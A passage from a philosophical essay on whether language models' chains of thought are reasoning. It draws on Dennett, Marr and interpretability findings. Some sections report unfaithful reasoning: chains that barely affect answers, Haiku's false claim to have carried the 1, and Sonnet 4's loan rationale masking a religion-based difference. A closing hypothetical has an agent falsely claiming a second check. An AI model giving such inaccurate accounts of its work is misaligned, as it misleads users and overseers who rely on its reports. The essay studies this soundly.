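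Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a reasoning model engages in a form of reasoning when it uses its own text as a scaffold, tries different routes and finds some of its own errors. They think this is true even if the model learned the process by imitating people and lacks their understanding, though they expect the lack of common sense to make its reasoning brittle. Stafiniak (2026), in *Dispersed Minds, Simulated Selves*, an essay written with Claude, compares the process with the philosopher Peter Carruthers's account of slow human thinking, in which inner speech and unconscious processes take turns, as they do in Frankish's account. If our own deliberate thinking works like this, the forward pass behind each written word is no reason to deny that the words are reasoning.

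It is less certain how far a model's text is open to criticism. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad tried a small test based on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that giving a reason means taking on a commitment you must then defend or withdraw. Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Claude preferred regulation, partly because these products can give "genuine comfort". Muhammad then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found the products worsened people's mental health. Claude agreed that this would be a reason to reconsider and said bans would become easier to defend, but it never withdrew the claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools we use in giving reasons, and not yet clear cases of a model giving them.

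This is one exchange, and Claude's caution seems reasonable. The studies were hypothetical, so a careful person might also have said only what would follow if they were real. A better test would supply actual evidence and check whether the model gave up the claim and whether it stopped relying on it later in the conversation.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue more generally that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, as when "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and get sick. The smell will keep making you feel ill even after you learn that someone had poisoned that particular plate, because knowing this doesn't break the association. You can break it through extinction, by smelling the dish repeatedly without getting sick, or through counterconditioning, by pairing the smell with something good.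 So by their test, a move from one thought to another is associative if extinction and counterconditioning are the only things that can change it directly, and reasons can't.

They then consider the ways of changing a language model. If a model has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", it will follow "sleep" with "furiously". Training it on Wikipedia will weaken this habit, which they count as extinction. They count low ratings for replies like "that's a stupid question" as counterconditioning. Raising the temperature makes the choice of tokens more random, but doesn't act on any particular step in thought. They find conversation the hardest case, but argue that it isn't a rational way to change the model either.

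The argument looks weakest in conversation. Suppose a user tells the density agent that its area figure includes lakes, and that she wants the density on land. The agent looks up the land area and divides by that. Her objection has changed how the agent gets from the question to the answer, in the way that a reason should. Gottlieb and colleagues could reply that the parameters haven't changed, so the next user will get the old calculation. But this shows only that the network hasn't learned anything, while the instance running in this conversation has. Gottlieb and colleagues mention the question of whether "the model" means the network or one running instance of it, and hope that their argument doesn't depend on the answer, but in this case it does.

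Even if they are right, the text may still belong on the personal level. When the word "unscrupulous" makes someone think of lawyers, the thought is still hers. A defender of the simple mapping would have to accept that a written step can be the model's own thinking without being something the model does for a reason.

### One token, two explanations

Drayson and Dänzer would object to the mapping because it sorts processes, whereas they apply Dennett's distinction to explanations or statements. The same token can have both kinds of explanation.

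In "about 124 people per square kilometre", the agent wrote "about" and not "exactly" because it had rounded the number, which is a reason the agent could have had. It wrote "about" and not "roughly" because software drew one of two likely tokens at random, which is something that happened in one of the agent's parts. Both explanations are true of the same word, so it makes no sense to ask which level the word is on.

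A defender can accept this and restate the mapping. On the restated view, every written word has a subpersonal explanation in terms of forward passes and sampling, but only events in the text also have a personal one. Nobody can give the agent's reason for the 2,000th number in a vector, for example. This reply works, and the restated claim is more interesting than the original because we can now ask whether personal explanations apply only to the text.

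### Silent steps and empty words

The "spider" in Sonnet's J-space suggests that it isn't. "Sonnet answered 8 because it took the animal to be a spider" looks like a personal-level explanation, and the experiment that swapped in "ant" suggests it is true.

Some written text does badly on the same tests. It would be odd to ask Qwen3-32B to justify the "Okay" that usually begins its reasoning. Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 raises a different problem, because Haiku did make the claim but never carried the 1.

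The defender could say that "Okay" is like a person's "um", which comes from the person but is no part of her argument. For "spider", the defender could reply that people have unspoken thoughts too. We could then extend the personal level to whatever the model is ready to put into words. Dennett's 1969 book supports this, because his term aware₁ depends on what can reach speech and, as *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* notes, he applied it to "persons (or whole systems)". The J-space fits that description fairly closely, since researchers find it by looking for what disposes a model to say particular words.

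The extension seems right, but it loses most of the mapping's simplicity. Anyone could see the dividing line when it was the edge of the text, but now it runs through the activations, and finding it requires the Jacobian lens or a similar tool.

### Text that does no work

A model can also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) identified the layers in which the tokens of a chain of thought affect the answer. Their influence was often confined to a narrow band of layers, and some plausible chains had hardly any effect on the answer. Bigger models didn't consistently rely on their text more than smaller ones, though models trained specifically to reason could depend on it more strongly and in a more structured way.

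The defender's best reply is that a person's words are hers whether or not they helped her reach her answer. A student who remembers the answer to an exam question may still write out the working to get the marks. Writing it is fully deliberate, though it isn't how she got the answer. By the same argument, a model's written reasoning can be something the whole agent does even if it plays no part in producing the answer.

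*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) describes a stranger human case. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If researchers then show the word "walk" only to the right half, the patient may get up and walk. The left half controls speech and never received the instruction, but the patient gives a fluent explanation for getting up. We would say that the patient gave the explanation and that it was wrong.

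The reply preserves the claim that written text is personal, but only by separating it from the claim that the text is the reasoning behind the answer. Dennett's remark about real reasons still applies to the second claim, which requires the reason to be among the causes of the answer. The defender needs experiments on each kind of task to show that it is.

Šekrst also draws on Dennett's later work, which describes the self as a "center of narrative gravity", a character in a story that the brain produces. On theories of this kind, conscious experience consists partly of a story that doesn't match the underlying processing. Šekrst argues that if developers make chains of thought faithful, the chains will lose the mismatch that makes them interesting to these theories. This goes too far, because a chain of thought can hold only a tiny part of what the network computes. Training for faithfulness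 could remove the false statements, but the chain of thought would still be a selective story.

### Whose reasoning it would be

The discussion so far assumes that the individual is the agent. If the individual were the network instead, the calculator's division would happen outside it and so would not be a subpersonal process.

A defender of the mapping can point out that it is mostly unaffected. The written plan can plausibly be attributed to the agent, the running conversation or the persona. The forward passes are only a part of each, or the machinery behind it. Only the calculator's classification changes, and the mapping covered tool calls, not what the tools do.

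That is true of the density run, but it depends on the text having a single owner. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network uses the chain of thought only to work out what the Assistant would say. If it does, the same plan could be personal for the network but not for the character the user is talking to. The defender then has to say who is reasoning before saying that the text is reasoning, and the tests can't help with this because each of them assumes an individual from the start.

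### Other ways to sort the same items

The table classifies some of the same items under four alternatives to Dennett's pair. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Dennett later distinguished three stances for predicting what a thing will do. Other philosophers rank a network's mechanisms by how much understanding they show, or separate the content of an explanation from the mechanism that produces it.

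| Item | Marr's level | Most useful stance | Tier of understanding | Content or mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Describes an algorithm | Intentional | Doesn't apply | Content |
| Calculator's division | All three | Design | Doesn't apply | Mechanism |
| Unwritten rounding | All three | Intentional | Unknown | Both |
| Silent "spider" | Algorithmic | Intentional or design | Concept linked to a fact | Both |
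| "6 + 9" feature | Algorithmic or implementation | Design | Between fact and principle | Mechanism |

### Marr's three levels

Marr called his levels computational, algorithmic and implementation, and illustrated them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register does addition, which explains why the order of your shopping items doesn't affect the bill. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them, and the implementation level covers its physical parts.

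In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply the scheme to language models. They put the training objective at the computational level and use it to explain some odd mistakes. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. This is presumably because 30 appears more often in text, and a system trained to predict text should be more accurate when the answer is more common.

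This example also shows that Marr's top level isn't the same as Dennett's personal level. The frequency of the number 30 helps explain why GPT-4 wrote it, but that frequency wasn't GPT-4's reason for writing it and would have been a bad one.

Marr's levels handle addition better than Dennett's distinction does, because they separate the problem from the algorithm used to solve it. Haiku solved the same problem as a child who carries the 1, but by different steps, so its explanation was right about the problem and wrong about the algorithm. We can also apply Marr's levels to the calculator without deciding whose part it is. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses the levels to argue that describing a model's mechanism doesn't by itself make talk of its beliefs redundant. This seems right, just as it remains true that a cash register adds when we have its wiring diagram.

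The borders between the levels are hard to place. Ku and colleagues put circuits and activation patching at the implementation level, and *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) puts all of interpretability there. But the circuit for 36 + 59 estimates the size of the answer, looks up the last digit and combines the two. That sounds like an algorithm, and one could reserve the implementation level for chips and memory. Training is also an algorithm, and it produces a network that runs other algorithms. The scheme can still be useful with unclear borders, since people can say which question they are asking. But we can't use it to determine whether a step was something the agent did, because an agent and each of its parts can have all three levels.

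### Justifying a decision without tracing it

For some purposes, we may not need to find the mechanism. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli asks what someone needs to know when a machine refuses her a loan or bail. He writes about systems that learn from labelled examples, not language models. He starts from Dennett's three stances. We can predict what a chainsaw will do from the laws of physics, which is the physical stance, but it is easier to use a diagram of its parts, which is the design stance. For more complicated things, the intentional stance is easier still.

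Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of something like beliefs and desires is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, as long as it also tracks how the system behaves. The explanation needn't be complete or describe how the system computed its answer. He puts deep networks in the same class as people, and we don't ask people for more than this. Nobody can follow a judge's brain processes, but we can still assess her reasons for a lenient sentence.

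Claude Sonnet 4's explanation for rejecting a loan application had the form Zerilli wants but failed his requirement to track behaviour, because Sonnet approved an application with the same debts when only the sentence about religion was different. People can therefore use his standard to identify a bad explanation without examining the network's internals, but only by comparing enough decisions, which a single applicant with one letter couldn't do.

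This is more useful to that applicant than Dennett's earlier pair, and it doesn't depend on whether Sonnet really believes anything. It is worse at separating the agent from its parts, since we can take the intentional stance towards either. It also doesn't let us choose between two sets of reasons that predict the same decisions, even if only one set helped cause those decisions.

### Tiers of understanding

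The simple mapping puts everything in the layers into one category, whether it is a memorised phrase or a general method. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, divide this category. They take understanding to be grasping connections, and distinguish three tiers of it.

At the lowest level, a network connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active on pictures of the bridge and on descriptions of it in several languages. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its own physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

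At the next tier, the network connects such concepts into facts and may track how they change. Their main example is a small network trained on Othello moves. Early probes needed a complicated formula to read the board from its activations. A later team found that much simpler probes worked if the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Changing the represented board also changed the network's moves. Towards the end of a game, though, the network seemed to rely less on this representation, perhaps because cruder shortcuts were good enough by then.

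The highest tier is grasping a principle that unifies many facts. The evidence for this tier includes "grokking", in which a network appears only to memorise its examples for a long time, then suddenly begins to get new ones right, usually while its internal organisation becomes simpler.

Haiku's addition falls somewhere between the upper two tiers, because it relies on something like a memorised table but uses it in a way that works for many sums. Calling the process "subpersonal" leaves out this useful detail. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that the same model contains both good and crude mechanisms, so a correct answer doesn't show which kind produced it.

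But the tiers don't show whether the whole model can use what one of its circuits has captured. A circuit could embody a general principle of addition while the model's explanations still described it as carrying the 1. We still need tests such as awareness and integration to find out whether the model understands how it adds, not just whether it has a good way of adding.

### Content and mechanism

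Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, would be less troubled by Haiku's explanation. When we ask people why they said something, we usually want reasons that would make the answer make sense, not a list of nerve cells, which they couldn't give us anyway. A language model asked "why?" also gives a justification at the level of content, which it produces through another round of the same token prediction. Choi thinks criticising the model for not describing its activations is a mistake, and suggests in passing that consciousness in people may operate at the level of content and unconscious processes at the level of mechanism.

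Carrying the 1 is a valid way to show that 36 + 59 is 95, so Haiku's reply fails only as a report of what Haiku did. Dennett's distinction puts the reply on the personal level, but doesn't separate judging it as a justification of the answer from judging it as a report.

Content and mechanism overlap. The silent "spider" has content, and it is also a pattern of activations that causes the next step. The question "why did you say that?" also isn't always a request for a justification. If a user asks the density agent why she should trust its area figure, "because I checked it against a second source" would be a good reason if it were true, but in the run the agent searched for the area only once. She needs to know whether the second search took place, so a plausible but false answer would mislead her.
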